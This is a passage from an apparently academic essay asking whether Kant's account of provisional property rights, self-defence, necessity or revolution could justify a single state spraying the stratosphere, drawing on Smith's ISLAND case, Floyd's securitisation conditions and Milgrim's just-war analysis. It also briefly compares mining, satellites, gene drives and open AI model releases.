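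The traveller also has a duty to leave the state of nature. Kant says that people who intend to stay in it do one another no wrong when they fight, but do wrong "in the highest degree" by wanting to stay. He ties this duty to provisional right, arguing that if nothing could belong to anyone even provisionally, there would be "no command to leave the state of nature".

The Kantian anarchists Slenzok and Trzcionka attack this connection by calling provisional ownership a logical impossibility. If they are right, Kantians have to derive the duty from the right to freedom alone. The charge is hard to answer if a provisional right is supposed to bind everyone and yet bind nobody. The anticipatory reading narrows the right to a claim that holds only against people who refuse to let a judge decide. That seems coherent, but it doesn't by itself show why the traveller must accept a judge. A Kantian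 would answer that the shepherd must be able to use the spring securely, which she cannot do until some authority can bind everyone to respect her use of it.

Pinheiro Walla offers two further reasons for leaving the state of nature. The first concerns dignity. Suppose the traveller buys hay from the shepherd and never pays, and a neighbour feeds her flock out of kindness. The sheep survive, but the shepherd has received charity instead of what the traveller owed her, and she may have to be grateful for it. The second reason is that without courts, a few conscientious people end up repairing the wrongs that others commit. The people who take morality most seriously may have to sacrifice the most, so public institutions protect them too.

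### Does the claim ever become conclusive?

On the usual interpretation, the shepherd's right stops being provisional when the valley gets a court under public law. Messina (2019), in *Kant's Provisionality Thesis*, argues that in a world like ours, with people like us, rights to external things can never fully stop being provisional, including states' rights to sovereignty and territory.

As Vujeva notes, Kant says in the *Doctrine of Right* (6:350) that rights can come to hold conclusively only "in a universal association of states". The valley's court might settle the matter between the shepherd and the traveller, but herders in the next valley have their own court and never accepted the first one. If they also use the water, they can still challenge her claim.

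Messina thinks the practical implications of this view are more modest than people have supposed. The local verdict can still bind everyone who falls under it, and the traveller cannot reopen the case each time he is thirsty. But if Messina is right, an owner cannot treat a ruling at home as final against people whom the court does not represent. States would be in the same position with their borders, and would have a continuing reason to bring their relations under shared law.

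### How long may someone put off doing what right requires?

Kant's *Towards Perpetual Peace* (1795) sets out terms for ending war between states. States must obey three of its six preliminary articles at once but have some room to delay the other three. One of these, the second article, forbids a state to acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift. States that have already done so must restore the acquired states' freedom. They may wait if acting too early would defeat the purpose, but they may not put off doing so "to a nonexistent date". Kant alludes to the emperor Augustus, who used to promise things for the Greek calends, a day that the Greek calendar did not have.

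This permission covers keeping a past acquisition, but not making a new one. Kant says the prohibition applies to the way of acquiring, "which from now on shall not hold", and not to the status of possession. Brecher thinks this distinction allows one law to contain both the prohibition and the permission. A law can forbid states from buying other states and still give a state that bought one last century time to release it. It could not also allow new purchases, because those are what it forbids.

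The purpose of the delay supports the same conclusion. Handing back a province overnight might leave it without courts or police, which would not make its people freer. Not buying the province carries no such danger. Kant similarly allows rulers to reform an unjust constitution gradually where hasty change would bring anarchy, because he thinks even a poor legal order is better than none. But they must keep reforming it.

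Suppose the shepherd obtained a second spring by a method that the valley's new law forbids. She might keep it for a season while she moves her flock, if giving it up at once would cause more disorder than it cured, but she may not use the same method to get a third spring in the meantime. This suggests that a state that was already spraying the stratosphere when common rules came into force might have reason to wind its programme down slowly, because stopping suddenly risks termination shock, but that would not give another state any reason to start.

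Delay is also easy to abuse. On Brecher's reading, other states may not force the holder to give everything back immediately, so it has some discretion over the timing, and it benefits from every extra year. In principle, the purpose of the delay limits that discretion. A holder that has let several good opportunities to give things back pass, or cannot say what it is waiting for, looks as if it never intends to do so.

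### Can provisional right guide politics in transition?

Pinheiro Walla warns against combining these ideas into a general theory of how to act while just institutions are missing or incomplete. In such a theory, people would have provisional rights and duties, and permissive laws would let them compromise until better institutions existed. She agrees that Kant's political thought can guide gradual reform and that *Perpetual Peace* allows postponement as a matter of prudence, but she objects to calling all of it provisional.

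She argues that in the *Doctrine of Right*, "provisional" describes the status of acquired rights. The shepherd's right is provisional because the shepherd cannot yet bind everyone conclusively, however convenient or peaceful the arrangement may be. The permissive law behind this right comes from the argument that it must be possible to own things, and has nothing to do with how fast reform should go. People must leave the state of nature because nobody there can settle what belongs to whom, and using "provisional" for anything temporary or imperfect hides that reason.

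She makes this point against the political theorist Heather Roff, who argues that duties of justice can also be provisional because they apply only to people able to carry them out. Pinheiro Walla replies that a person who can't perform a particular action still has the duty. If the traveller is too ill to walk to the founding of the court, he still has a duty to help found it, and can send word that he will accept its decisions or come when he is better.

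Her warning about the word is convincing, but a theory of transition might still work. If Brecher is right, the permissive laws in both works combine a general prohibition with the conditions under which it doesn't hold. He also thinks that first acquisition in the state of nature closely resembles the cases in *Perpetual Peace*, because both permissions depend on a condition that people have a duty to leave behind. A Kantian account of politics in transition could use that structure without claiming that every temporary measure is a provisional right. It would have to specify which prohibition normally applies to an act and what condition suspends it, and the permission would end when that condition ended.

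## Is deploying a technology like claiming unowned property?

The shepherd may hold her spring before the valley has a court, provided she is ready to let a judge decide. A first mover could try to borrow her defence. Kant never applies his account of property to technology, so the argument has to be reconstructed:

1. The mere lack of an authority is no reason to keep people from using a means that is available to them.
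2. The technology is such a means.
3. So the first mover may use it now, as long as it accepts that a shared regime may later change or end that use.

The first premise is close to Kant's view that acquiring things does not depend on everyone's consent. A first mover would point out that if all 193 member states of the United Nations had to agree, any one of them could veto a technology that might save lives.

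However, Kant's argument counts only against banning uses that leave everyone else's freedom intact, a condition that the first premise leaves out. The first mover therefore has to show in the second premise that its technology can be used in that way.

### Keeping off a thing and having it land on you

Suppose the shepherd catches a wild fox. Since nobody owned it, she can claim it and decide what other people may do with it. Ripstein says that an owner may give the fox to anyone she likes, but may not dump its rotting carcass on someone else's land without permission.

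The same seems true of a government's aircraft and sulphur, although Ripstein is not writing about either. The government may fully own both and still have no right to release the sulphur where it will come down on people abroad. When the shepherd claims a spring, the traveller only has to keep off it, but a farmer can't avoid falling sulphur by keeping off the government's property.

Sulphate pollution can damage people's lungs, which puts the first mover in a worse position than the shepherd. The shepherd had an advantage over the traveller because she was ready to go to court and he was not. But Ripstein notes that the lack of mutual assurance in the state of nature weakens only acquired rights, such as rights to land. People's rights over their own bodies are innate, so they may protect themselves whether or not a court exists. Offering to accept a judge's ruling later therefore doesn't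 give a first mover permission to harm anyone's lungs in the meantime.

Crops are a little different, because the farmer has acquired them. The first mover might object that the farmer owns them under his own country's law, which doesn't bind outsiders conclusively. That is true if Messina is right that acquired rights always remain somewhat provisional. But the first mover's ownership of its aircraft is no more conclusive, so it can hardly raise this objection while asking the farmer to respect its own property.

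Rain is the hardest case, because a farmer owns his field but not next year's monsoon. On Ripstein's account, people do not violate anyone's rights by using up or changing unowned things, even when they do so as a foreseeable side effect of something else. The first mover could therefore argue that a farmer who loses the rain he was counting on is like the stamp collector who was saving up for a stamp when somebody else bought it, since neither owned what he lost.

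This argument exposes a weakness in judging deployments by the rules of property, since a failed monsoon may be the worst effect of spraying. One answer is that Kant gives each person an original right to be "wherever nature or chance" has placed them. A drought that drives the farmer off his land arguably violates that right, even if nobody ever owned the rain. It is harder to apply the right to a smaller loss of rain that leaves him poorer but still on his farm. In either case, the effect on his prospects isn't enough to make him subject to the first mover's choice, because by that standard buying the stamp would be wrong too.

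### Five technologies compared

Some technologies are much more like a fenced spring than others, and three questions help to sort them. The first is whether using the technology excludes others, as a property right does. The second is whether it puts others at risk, which Kant's defence of property does not cover. The third is whether it can be undone. The shepherd's right is provisional because a court could still move her fence, so a promise to accept later revision means little if nothing will be left to revise. Applying these questions to technologies is an inference from Kant's account, and so are the answers.

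| Case | Does use exclude others? | Does it put others at risk? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore from the Moon or seabed | Yes, from the ore taken | Little on the Moon, more on the seabed | Ownership can; damage to the seabed may not be |
| Orbital positions | Yes, while the satellite is there | Some, from collisions and debris | Usually, unless debris builds up |
| Stratospheric particles | Not directly, but others must hold back for it to work as planned | Yes, worldwide | Easily at first, dangerously later |
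| Gene drives | No | Yes, wherever the species spreads | Perhaps not |
| A widely released AI system | No | Yes, depending on what it can do | No, once many people have copies |

Mining the Moon is the closest match. A company that digs up a tonne of lunar ore asks others to leave that tonne alone, and a later regime could tax it, share out the proceeds or give the site to someone else. Mining the deep seabed fits less well. The machines stir up clouds of sediment that can drift and smother animals outside the mined area, and the metal-bearing nodules take millions of years to form. A court could reassign the profits but couldn't put the nodules back. (Treaties cover both places, though states disagree about what they allow.)

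A satellite in orbit is in some ways easier to justify than the shepherd's fence. Ripstein points out that a person who is walking takes up space that nobody else can then use, but puts nobody under a new obligation, because everyone already had a duty not to push her aside. A satellite that only occupies its position seems similar. Its operator seems more like the shepherd when it claims the position for a replacement after the satellite stops working. The analogy fails when satellites collide, because the fragments endanger everyone else's satellites and, in high orbits, can stay up for centuries.

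Two governments can't each have the global temperature they want, so a country that sprays the stratosphere to reach a target needs the others to hold back or coordinate with it, even though its spraying doesn't physically stop them from doing the same. The shepherd who fences one spring may leave others for the traveller, but there is only one climate. Spraying also becomes harder to undo than a fence, which the shepherd can take down on the day a court orders it. A government can easily stop at first, but the danger of termination shock, the rapid warming that follows a sudden stop, grows with time, so a government that has sprayed for forty years can't safely stop right away.

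A gene drive is a genetic change designed to pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of about half, so that it spreads through a wild population. Scientists hope to use gene drives against mosquitoes that carry malaria. Although nobody owns wild mosquitoes, releasing a gene drive may differ from claiming unowned property, because mosquitoes could carry the change into countries that never agreed to it, and it may be impossible to recall. The lives it might save could be an excellent reason to release it, but that reason has nothing to do with property. Some researchers are trying to design drives that die out after several generations, which would leave more decisions to a later authority.

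Releasing an AI system widely is close to the opposite of fencing a spring, because a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, lets anyone use it. Other people may object to the fraud or the attacks on computer systems that some users will commit with it. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer can't withdraw them. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can switch it off, so it can more credibly promise to obey later rules.

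Kant's permissive law lets whoever first takes an unowned thing exclude others from it, which is useful to a mining company or a satellite operator. But people who object to particles, gene drives and AI systems mostly aren't asking to use them, so a power to exclude others doesn't answer their objection. A first mover that claimed something larger, such as the right to set the planet's temperature, would be claiming to decide for everyone, which only an omnilateral will could authorise.

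### What Kantians say about shared natural systems

Kantians who write about the environment have mostly asked how much people may take from a shared resource and how they may use it. In *Kant goes fishing*, Breitenbach (2005) considers property in overused resources, with marine fisheries as her example. She reads a Kantian property right as a relation between people regarding an object, justified only if it can be made universal in the circumstances. If three crews fish a large sea, each can have a right to catch as much as it likes, but if three thousand crews had the same right, the fish would soon run out. A first mover therefore can't defend its use of a shared system just by pointing out that the same use was harmless when fewer people were doing it.

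Hickey, in *Climate Change, Distributive Justice, and “Pre-Institutional” Limits on Resource Appropriation*, applies a similar idea to the Earth's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases without dangerous climate change. This capacity is scarce and unowned, and what one person uses up is no longer available to others. Since Kant allows acquisition before law only in anticipation of a civil condition, Hickey rules out claims that institutions could not reasonably ratify later. If a hundred people share the capacity and one of them, who is entitled to 1 per cent, takes 2 per cent, she leaves too little for someone else or helps push everyone past the safe limit. She therefore wrongs others, even if nobody can identify whom.

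Hickey admits that nobody can calculate fair shares exactly, but he thinks some patterns are plainly indefensible, such as the average American using more than thirty times as much as the average Bangladeshi. He thinks such wrongs can't be legally remedied until there are institutions to do it, but that they don't lapse in the meantime. A later authority might tax people on what they had already used.

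He also compares Kant with Locke. On his Lockean view, as long as some people lack secure means of survival, anyone who uses more than she needs to survive must give up the surplus or share its benefits with them. His Kantian view protects a larger share, enough for a person to direct her own life. People who have more than that must help everyone else reach the same level.

Hickey writes about emissions, so applying his test to spraying is an inference. The test does count against a government that has used far more than its share of the atmosphere and then sprays to avoid cutting its emissions, because such a government could hardly claim to be anticipating fair rules. But it is less helpful for choosing how much cooling to aim for, because people can't divide the global temperature into shares as they can a carbon budget.

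Pinheiro Walla argues in *Kant on Territorial Rights* that territorial rights provide a better, "relatively omnilateral" standard for how much may be acquired. The word "relatively" matters here because a territory's law can settle claims among its own people, but the effects of spraying reach people outside it. Lo Re (2022), in *A Kantian Argument for Sustainable Property Use*, describes another of Pinheiro Walla's arguments, which starts from the right to be wherever nature or chance has placed one. It concludes that states' territorial rights give them enforceable duties to address climate change and to help those it affects most, particularly refugees and migrants. So a state that relies on its sovereignty to justify spraying may also owe something to people whom the spraying displaces.

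In *Common Possession of the Earth and Cosmopolitan Right*, Pinheiro Walla (2016) argues more broadly that acquired rights should not be treated as inflexible when doing so would defeat the reason for having them. This suggests that a first mover's claim to a shared system should give way if it leaves many people unable to pursue their own ends.

Lo Re is concerned with how people use what they own. He begins with Attila Ataner's argument that an owner who destroys a finite resource contradicts Kant's reason for allowing ownership, because usable things are supposed to remain usable. Lo Re thinks this would forbid too much, since it blurs the line between destroying a thing and consuming it. He also thinks Ataner confuses being physically able to use a thing with being entitled to own it. Lo Re argues instead that a person who acquires something acknowledges that others must be able to have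 property too. She therefore has a duty, from that moment, not to use it in ways that reduce their chances, though she may, for example, fell a forest if she replants it.

He calls a breach of this duty a formal wrong, meaning that it wrongs humanity as such without necessarily violating any particular person's rights. He models this on Kant's notorious view of lying. Lo Re thinks that, within Kant's framework, someone who saves a friend by lying to a murderer about where the friend is hiding could still be punished. By the same reasoning, a first mover that took an unacceptable gamble with everyone's climate might have done wrong even if the outcome was good. That conclusion is more plausible than the one about lying, and people can reach it without Kant, because a driver who speeds past a school has done something wrong even if he hits nobody.

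Kantians need not oppose all interference with nature. In his essays on history, Kant treats growing skill in altering nature as part of human progress. A Kantian could accept solar geoengineering in principle and still object to gambling with the well-being of future generations and of people in poor countries, who did least to cause global warming.

Urgency doesn't remove the need for lawful change either. Vereb (2021), in *Kant, Revolution, and Climate*, argues that Kant's preference for reform over revolution is compatible with restructuring society to make it sustainable, but not with unlawful violence for the sake of the environment. He mentions a possible exception for collective self-defence in a state of nature, which is how Kant describes the relations between states. Vereb also suggests that the idea of common ownership of the earth might ground a future Kantian climate ethic.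 This idea might help with the farmer's rain, since it gives people a stake in the planet that doesn't depend on what they have acquired. But it doesn't yet provide a way to tell how much change to the weather is too much.

### If every action carries some risk

The first mover can reasonably reply that ordinary life would be impossible if nobody could endanger others without their agreement. Lighting a stove might burn down a neighbour's house, and driving to work might kill a pedestrian, so both would be forbidden without the agreement of everyone at risk. The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised much the same difficulty for theories of individual rights. A Kantian should take this objection seriously, because a duty to get permission from everyone who might be endangered would bring back the universal veto that Kant rejected.

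The reply defeats the case for banning all unilateral risk, but it doesn't show that spraying the stratosphere is like driving. Kant's general test of right is whether an action can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. Drivers endanger one another, but they can all drive under the same rules, and each gains roughly the same kind of freedom. If every government sprayed as much as it saw fit, none could control the result. A rule letting each government release a few kilograms for research would pass the test easily, so whether a release passes depends on its size and effect.

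That calls for a threshold, and the sources do not give one. Multiplying the chance of harm by its severity would be a start, but the threshold would have to account for both the risk to each person and the total expected harm. Suppose a programme gives each of eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Each person might dismiss a risk that small, and a threshold based only on individual risk would allow the programme, even though about eight thousand people would be expected to die. But a threshold based only on the total might forbid something as ordinary as road traffic.

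It would also have to account for who bears the risk and who benefits. A country that sprays to protect its own people from heat imposes more on its neighbours if they alone risk drought than if it shares that risk. It also matters whether people can protect themselves. Someone who fears traffic can often stay away from a busy road, but can't get away from changes to the stratosphere. Whether the damage can be repaired matters too, because a first mover can replace a lost harvest with money or grain, but can't replace a lost life or an extinct species.

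Lastly, the threshold needs a baseline. A first mover will compare the world after spraying with one that goes on warming, and may find that most people are safer. The farmer may compare the world after spraying with the monsoon he has always had. Both comparisons are informative, because the first shows what would happen without the programme and the second shows how much he has already lost, possibly to emissions from the country now offering to help.

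Some releases are clearly below or above any sensible threshold for risk, so no court is needed to judge them. A kilogram of sulphur dioxide won't shift the monsoon, and a programme likely to starve millions is unacceptable. Between these extremes, honest governments would disagree about how much risk is too much. They would also disagree about how large the risk is, because climate models differ on what would happen to rainfall in particular regions. Agreeing on a threshold in advance would settle only the first disagreement. Governments would still need someone other than the first mover to judge whether its programme stayed below the threshold.

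## Can self-defence, necessity or injustice suffered justify acting alone?

A government whose country is about to disappear under the sea may say that its geoengineering programme is self-defence, and most people accept that someone fighting for her life may do things that others may not. The philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith (2021), in *Who May Geoengineer*, rejects this defence but argues that such a country might be justified on other grounds.

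His test case, ISLAND, concerns Oceania, an imaginary, moderately wealthy island nation that emits little greenhouse gas. Rising seas will soon cover it. Sea walls would cost too much or fail to hold, and the international climate regime works too slowly to help. So Oceania develops a long-lasting airborne particle and sprays it into the stratosphere. The cooling, together with other countries' emission cuts and some adaptation, saves the island.

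Spraying particles to protect Oceania from rising seas looks like self-defence. Suppose an upstream country builds a dam, knowing that it will destroy all of its neighbour's farmland. Smith (2016, in the blog series *Who May Geoengineer*) thinks the neighbour may use military force to destroy the dam if it meets the usual conditions for a just war. Just war theory lets a state defend its territory and political independence, and rising seas threaten both. The big emitters aren't trying to flood Oceania, but like the dam's builders, they know the harm they cause. So it seems that Oceania may spray particles if the neighbour may destroy the dam.

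A successful plea would give Oceania protection as well as permission, because an attacker has no right to stop his victim from fighting back.

### Who is attacking the island?

Smith points out that people may defend themselves only against unjustified threats. A man may not fight off a police officer who has a valid warrant for his arrest, and Nazi Germany had no right to defend itself against the Normandy landings. The threat to Oceania comes from the combined emissions of a vast number of people. Each person's emissions are harmless on their own, and some of those people are entitled to emit. A growing share live in developing countries and burn fuel to escape dire poverty. Their claim seems at least as strong as Oceania's.

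Oceania could answer that the problem would be manageable without the excess emissions of the rich. Smith replies, first, that even people who emit too much may not deserve to suffer for it. If a rich country cut its emissions fast enough to save Oceania, its own poor and young people might suffer terribly, which gives it some justification for going more slowly. Second, particles can't be aimed at the guilty the way a pilot can aim at a dam, so the harm from Oceania's self-defence would fall largely on the people who had done least to threaten it. The worst disruption to rainfall will probably come in Africa and Asia, where most of the people who emit in order to subsist live, and where governments are least able to cope with a failed harvest.

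The first reply is less convincing because it may show only that the rich emitters have an excuse, and people are allowed to defend themselves against someone with an excuse, such as a man who attacks in his sleep. The second reply is much harder to answer because it doesn't depend on what the emitters deserve. A farmer who loses his rain may not have been threatening anyone.

### Stopping a threat and moving it elsewhere

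Armies kill bystanders too, and people don't always condemn them for it. According to the doctrine of double effect, a harmful act can be permissible if the harm is an unintended side effect and the good outweighs it. Oceania could say that a failed monsoon is a side effect of saving itself.

Smith thinks spraying redirects the threat onto other people, and he uses two stories about an assassin to distinguish this from harming them by accident. In Accident, the assassin attacks a woman in her apartment. She shoots at him and misses, and the bullet goes through the wall and hits a bystander. In Redirection, she sees him coming and changes the number on her apartment, so that he attacks her innocent neighbour instead.

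Accident seems much easier to defend. Smith argues that hitting the bystander does nothing to protect the woman, whereas the attack on the neighbour is, in some sense, part of how she protects herself. In the 2021 article, Smith adds that this is true even if the woman only wants to send the killer to another apartment, because the harm is too close to what she does to count as a side effect. The amount of risk can't explain the difference between the cases, because firing a gun in an apartment building is dangerous and the trick with the number might not work.

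He groups spraying with Redirection because the cooling that saves the island also disturbs the rain. Oceania would be just as safe if the rains came as usual, but that doesn't clearly separate the two cases, since the trick with the number would also work if the neighbour were out. A clearer difference is that the trick sends the assassin himself next door, whereas spraying doesn't move the rising sea from Oceania to the farmer's field. Spraying creates a new danger while removing the old one.

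It may be more like fumigating a house with a gas that kills the termites but always drifts next door and poisons the neighbours. Nobody would say the householder had redirected the termites, but the neighbours would still have a serious complaint, because he knew where the gas would go. So even if Smith is wrong about redirection, as he admits he could be, Oceania can't treat the farmer's loss like harm from a stray bullet.

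In his University of Washington dissertation, *Geoengineering as Defensive War*, Milgrim (2026) accepts that spraying redirects harm but doesn't think this settles whether it is wrong. He thinks a state must also justify the redirection and openly acknowledge what it is doing. He adds that several threatened countries might spray at once and keep redirecting harm to one another.

One of Smith's reviewers worried that his view would also forbid a bystander from turning a runaway trolley away from several people and towards one. Smith answers that the bystander is permitted to do this partly because she isn't in danger herself. He thinks Oceania is more like a person on the track who, after a negligent driver has refused to stop the trolley, sends it towards somebody else. He suspects that people's intuitions about that case are unclear.

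### The hiker and the cabin boy

If Oceania pleaded necessity, it would not have to identify an aggressor. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into a cabin to survive, though the owner has done nothing to endanger him. Smith replies that a plea of necessity usually succeeds because what the person takes matters much less than what he saves, as a damaged door matters much less than the hiker's life.

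The plea of necessity is much weaker when the stakes are equal. In *R v Dudley and Stephens*, an English case of 1884, two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a sick cabin boy to stay alive. The court convicted them of murder, though Smith thinks people's intuitions about the case are less certain. He contrasts it with an operation that kills one conjoined twin to save the other when both would otherwise die. That twin would have died anyway, but some of the people who would die because Oceania sprayed would otherwise have lived.

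Oceania could argue that spraying would save far more people than it killed. Smith notes that this is probably true only if Oceania counts people who live elsewhere. Oceania would then be violating the basic rights of some foreigners for the sake of other foreigners, and neither group would have asked it to choose between them. The hiker only makes an exception for himself in an emergency, whereas Oceania would be deciding how to distribute danger around the world.

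### Is climate change an unjust war?

Other philosophers think the self-defence argument can succeed if people take the comparison with war more seriously. Kyle Fruh and Marcus Hedahl argued in 2019 that climate change is an unjust war against the countries it will destroy. They say modern just war theory is concerned more with whether someone has violated a state's sovereignty than with why. They hope this will frighten rich countries into acting before anyone has to spray.

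Milgrim argues that a state that sprays on its own commits an act of war, because it knowingly imposes severe harm on other countries, and that climate change is itself an unjust aggression. The rules of war apply to spraying only if the first claim is true, and Oceania has a defensive reason to spray only if the second is. Milgrim concludes that low-emitting countries facing severe climate damage may in principle spray in self-defence, and that high emitters can't plead self-defence in return, because they were the first aggressors.

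That last step seems right about the high emitters, just as a robber can't complain when the shopkeeper fights back, but it doesn't settle what Oceania may do to everyone else. Milgrim counts India as a "gray-area" state because it is the world's third-largest emitter but emits little per person, and it already suffers from drought and disrupted monsoons. If Oceania's spraying worsened India's monsoon, the Indian government could use most of Oceania's argument against Oceania.

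Milgrim reports that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner also warns that several parties may plead self-defence at once, leaving it unclear who may help whom. Gardiner stresses that self-defence has strict limits and that harming others must be a last resort. Milgrim agrees that just war theory can't yet handle such conflicts, because it was designed for wars between identifiable enemies, and wants to revise it.

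Floyd (2023), in *Solar Geoengineering*, does without an aggressor altogether. She treats spraying as a case of securitisation, which means responding to something as a security threat with exceptional measures that would normally be off limits. On her theory, a state may do this if it meets five conditions:

1. There is a real threat to the survival or essential character of something.
2. What it wants to protect deserves protection, because it meets basic human needs.
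3. It sincerely intends to protect it.
4. The expected good is greater than the expected harm.
5. The measure has a reasonable chance of working, and a better one than less harmful alternatives.

Floyd thinks Fruh and Hedahl set the bar for a threat too high, because they require a country to be disappearing or becoming uninhabitable. The Saami people of the Arctic, for example, may keep their land but lose the snow their reindeer herding depends on. She also thinks Fruh and Hedahl pay too little attention to numbers. Fiji, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands and the Maldives together have about 1.6 million people, while India has about 1.3 billion. If spraying saved the islands but made India slightly too cold, the small harm to so many people might outweigh the great harm the islanders avoided, though she admits this is hard to judge.

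More controversially, Floyd doesn't require the consent of the people whom the spraying is supposed to save. She argues that her other conditions already cover any decisive reason they might have for refusing, such as that the plan is disproportionate or unlikely to work. In her view, undemocratic governments and private actors may also spray if they meet the conditions. Once less harmful options have failed, a capable actor may even have a duty to spray, unless this would require too great a sacrifice. She says these conclusions make her uneasy.

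Floyd's argument about consent works only if somebody applies the conditions correctly, and the actor that wants to spray will be the one applying them. She mentions that the Saami oppose solar geoengineering. A foreign government might sincerely conclude that spraying would save the Saami way of life, while the Saami sincerely conclude that it wouldn't. If the government goes ahead, its judgement prevails because it has the aircraft. The farmer is worse off still, since Floyd's argument is about the consent of the people being rescued, and he isn't one of them.

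### Both sides could plead self-defence

Martin and Moore examine how such a conflict could turn violent. Governments already describe drought, food shortages and mass displacement as security threats when climate change causes them, so a country would probably do the same if Oceania's programme caused them. It would begin with diplomacy and perhaps economic sanctions. If Oceania continued the programme, the affected country might consider force.

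The UN Charter allows a state to use force without the target's consent if the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence against an armed attack. The Council could authorise force to stop spraying, but Martin and Moore think any state capable of spraying would probably have an ally there with a veto. The International Court of Justice regards an armed attack as the gravest kind of force. Spraying doesn't fit that description, so a country that bombed Oceania's airfields without the Council's authorisation would probably be breaking the law.

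By the same standard, Oceania couldn't claim that greenhouse gas emissions were an armed attack, though this is an inference from their account. This limit matters less for Oceania, because spraying isn't a use of force and so doesn't need the self-defence exception. But Oceania still can't make its moral argument for self-defence simply by pointing to the legal right.

Martin and Moore doubt that the law would hold governments back. Several Western states now accept that a cyber-attack can count as an armed attack if it does as much damage as a conventional one, a view few lawyers would have held twenty years earlier. After 2001, the United States argued for using force against hostile regimes before any attack was imminent. International lawyers overwhelmingly rejected the idea, but that didn't prevent the invasion of Iraq.

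Governments could also appeal to humanitarian intervention, arguing that if states may use force to stop a government from harming its own people, they may surely use it to stop one from harming people all over the world. Martin and Moore acknowledge that a government could reverse this argument and describe its spraying as a humanitarian intervention to protect people from the heat.

So a plea of self-defence might protect Oceania from the high emitters, but not from a country whose rain had failed.

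### Rebelling against the powerful

Smith's own proposal starts from his view that high-emitting states dominate low-emitting ones, meaning that they have superior power and nobody can hold them to account. Even a kind dictator dominates his subjects in this sense, because he can choose to stop being kind.

Low emitters have little to bargain with, since their emissions are too small to matter and they need an agreement much more urgently than high emitters do. High emitters are also richer and better armed, and have more influence in international institutions. Even if they keep the promises they made in the 2015 Paris Agreement, they will still have decided what happens to low emitters. Oceania has no global election or climate court through which to challenge them.

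Oceania might therefore present its spraying as civil disobedience, an idea Smith finds in the writer Oliver Morton's work. The shock could shame rich countries into acting. Smith objects that when civil rights protesters sat at segregated lunch counters in Nashville, they violated the owners' legal right to turn Black customers away, a right nobody should have had. Spraying could violate farmers' claims to food and water, which they really are entitled to. Smith (2016), in the second part of *Who May Geoengineer*, also notes that people who commit civil disobedience traditionally show respect for their fellow citizens by accepting punishment. Oceania couldn't do this, because no world legislature or court has the standing to punish it.

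Smith concludes that spraying would have to be a revolution, by which he means collective action that violates well-justified rules in order to change basic political relations. A revolution may be the right response when the existing order is intolerable and every rightful way of changing it is closed. His argument can therefore permit harm to innocent people, which self-defence couldn't. He accepts that Oceania would violate the farmer's rights, rather than treating the farmer's loss as a side effect, and asks whether a better order could make up for the violation.

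Smith's argument partly resembles Brandt's and Ypi's reading of Kant, on which a permissive law can excuse a wrong that is the only way to reach a lawful order. If the resemblance holds, people could also use Smith's argument to excuse almost anything for the sake of a distant goal. Smith tries to prevent this by setting conditions.

Oceania can't appeal to revolution if it only wants to save itself. It must sincerely and publicly aim to end the domination, at least in climate politics. It must also include other dominated peoples, especially those the spraying is likely to harm, and give them a real part in deciding how to do it. In France, the revolutionaries at first took the concerns of some nobles and clergy seriously, though many in those classes opposed them. Smith also expects Oceania to make sacrifices. It might have to choose a weaker programme that is less likely to disrupt the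 rains abroad, and spend more on its own sea walls.

He therefore says that Oceania "will not be able to act unilaterally", meaning that it needs the other dominated peoples to act with it. He doesn't require the high emitters' consent, so a coalition of dominated states would still be a first mover in relation to everyone outside it.

Lastly, the revolution has to succeed. Smith doesn't think it is enough that the revolutionaries expected success, or even that success was very likely. His first reason is that the victims have done nothing to lose their rights, and only real improvements could make up for violating those rights. His second reason is that people who resist a revolution are often justified. If Oceania were justified from its first flight, it would be difficult to see how a neighbour could be right to stop it. On his view, the neighbour does no wrong by resisting at the time,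 but may no longer resist on those grounds once Oceania has won and made things better. If Oceania fails, it acted wrongly, and others may punish it.

The permission is therefore weaker than the one self-defence seemed to offer. While the aircraft are flying, nobody has to leave them alone.

Smith suggests that spraying could reduce domination by making high emitters depend on Oceania and its allies. Some economists think the United States and Canada could warm by 2.5 degrees without losing much overall, but they assume that this takes a century or more. No country could cope with that much warming in a termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if spraying suddenly stopped. Oceania and its allies would control when spraying stopped, so the high emitters would have to cut their emissions to be safe. Smith compares this to mutually assured destruction, in which neither side can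 launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself. He admits that this is speculative.

The threat would be hard to believe, because Oceania would be threatening to bring back the warming that was about to drown it. It would also endanger poor farmers more than the Americans and Canadians it was meant to frighten, because the farmers would be less able to survive a sudden rise in temperature. Those farmers would also depend on Oceania's decisions. Unless their governments could overrule Oceania within the coalition, Oceania would be dominating them by Smith's own definition.

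### Can success guide a decision in advance?

An adviser who tells Oceania's president that the first flight will be justified if it leads to a fairer world in twenty years hasn't told her whether to order it. Floyd's theory is easier to use because it depends on the chance of success before anyone acts. Under that theory, a government that judges the chances properly and is then unlucky has still acted permissibly. In 2016, Smith himself set a similar requirement for people engaged in civil disobedience, who had to have a reasonable and true belief that their chance of success was good enough.

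The president could get some guidance from Smith's other conditions by checking whether the countries most likely to lose their rain helped choose the programme, whether she has made its political aims public, and whether Oceania has given anything up. If the answers are no, she shouldn't send the aircraft, whatever the odds.

The success condition can also guide the president a little, much as strict liability does. In some legal systems, a person who keeps a tiger has to pay for any injury it causes, however careful she was. She may not know whether the tiger will escape, but she knows that a strong cage won't excuse her if it does. Similarly, the president knows that she won't be able to justify herself to a ruined farmer by saying that the odds were good. This should make her look for better odds, and for less dangerous ways to press the high emitters.

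The president still has to decide under uncertainty, and Smith and Floyd would have to give her much the same advice, which is to estimate the chance of success as well as she can and compare it with the alternatives. If the programme fails, Floyd would say that the farmer has suffered from a justified act, while Smith would say that Oceania has wronged him. Smith's answer seems fairer to the farmer, who never agreed to the gamble, but it may work better as an account of who has been wronged than as a test of whether to act. The president's decision could be reasonable when she made it and still turn out to wrong him.

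A more serious difficulty is that someone has to decide whether the revolution has succeeded. Domination might ease after ten years and return after thirty. Oceania would want to announce success early, and the countries that had lost their rain might never agree. The most convincing sign of success would be an institution with the power to rule against Oceania, because it could also settle this dispute.

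### When those with the best claim cannot spray

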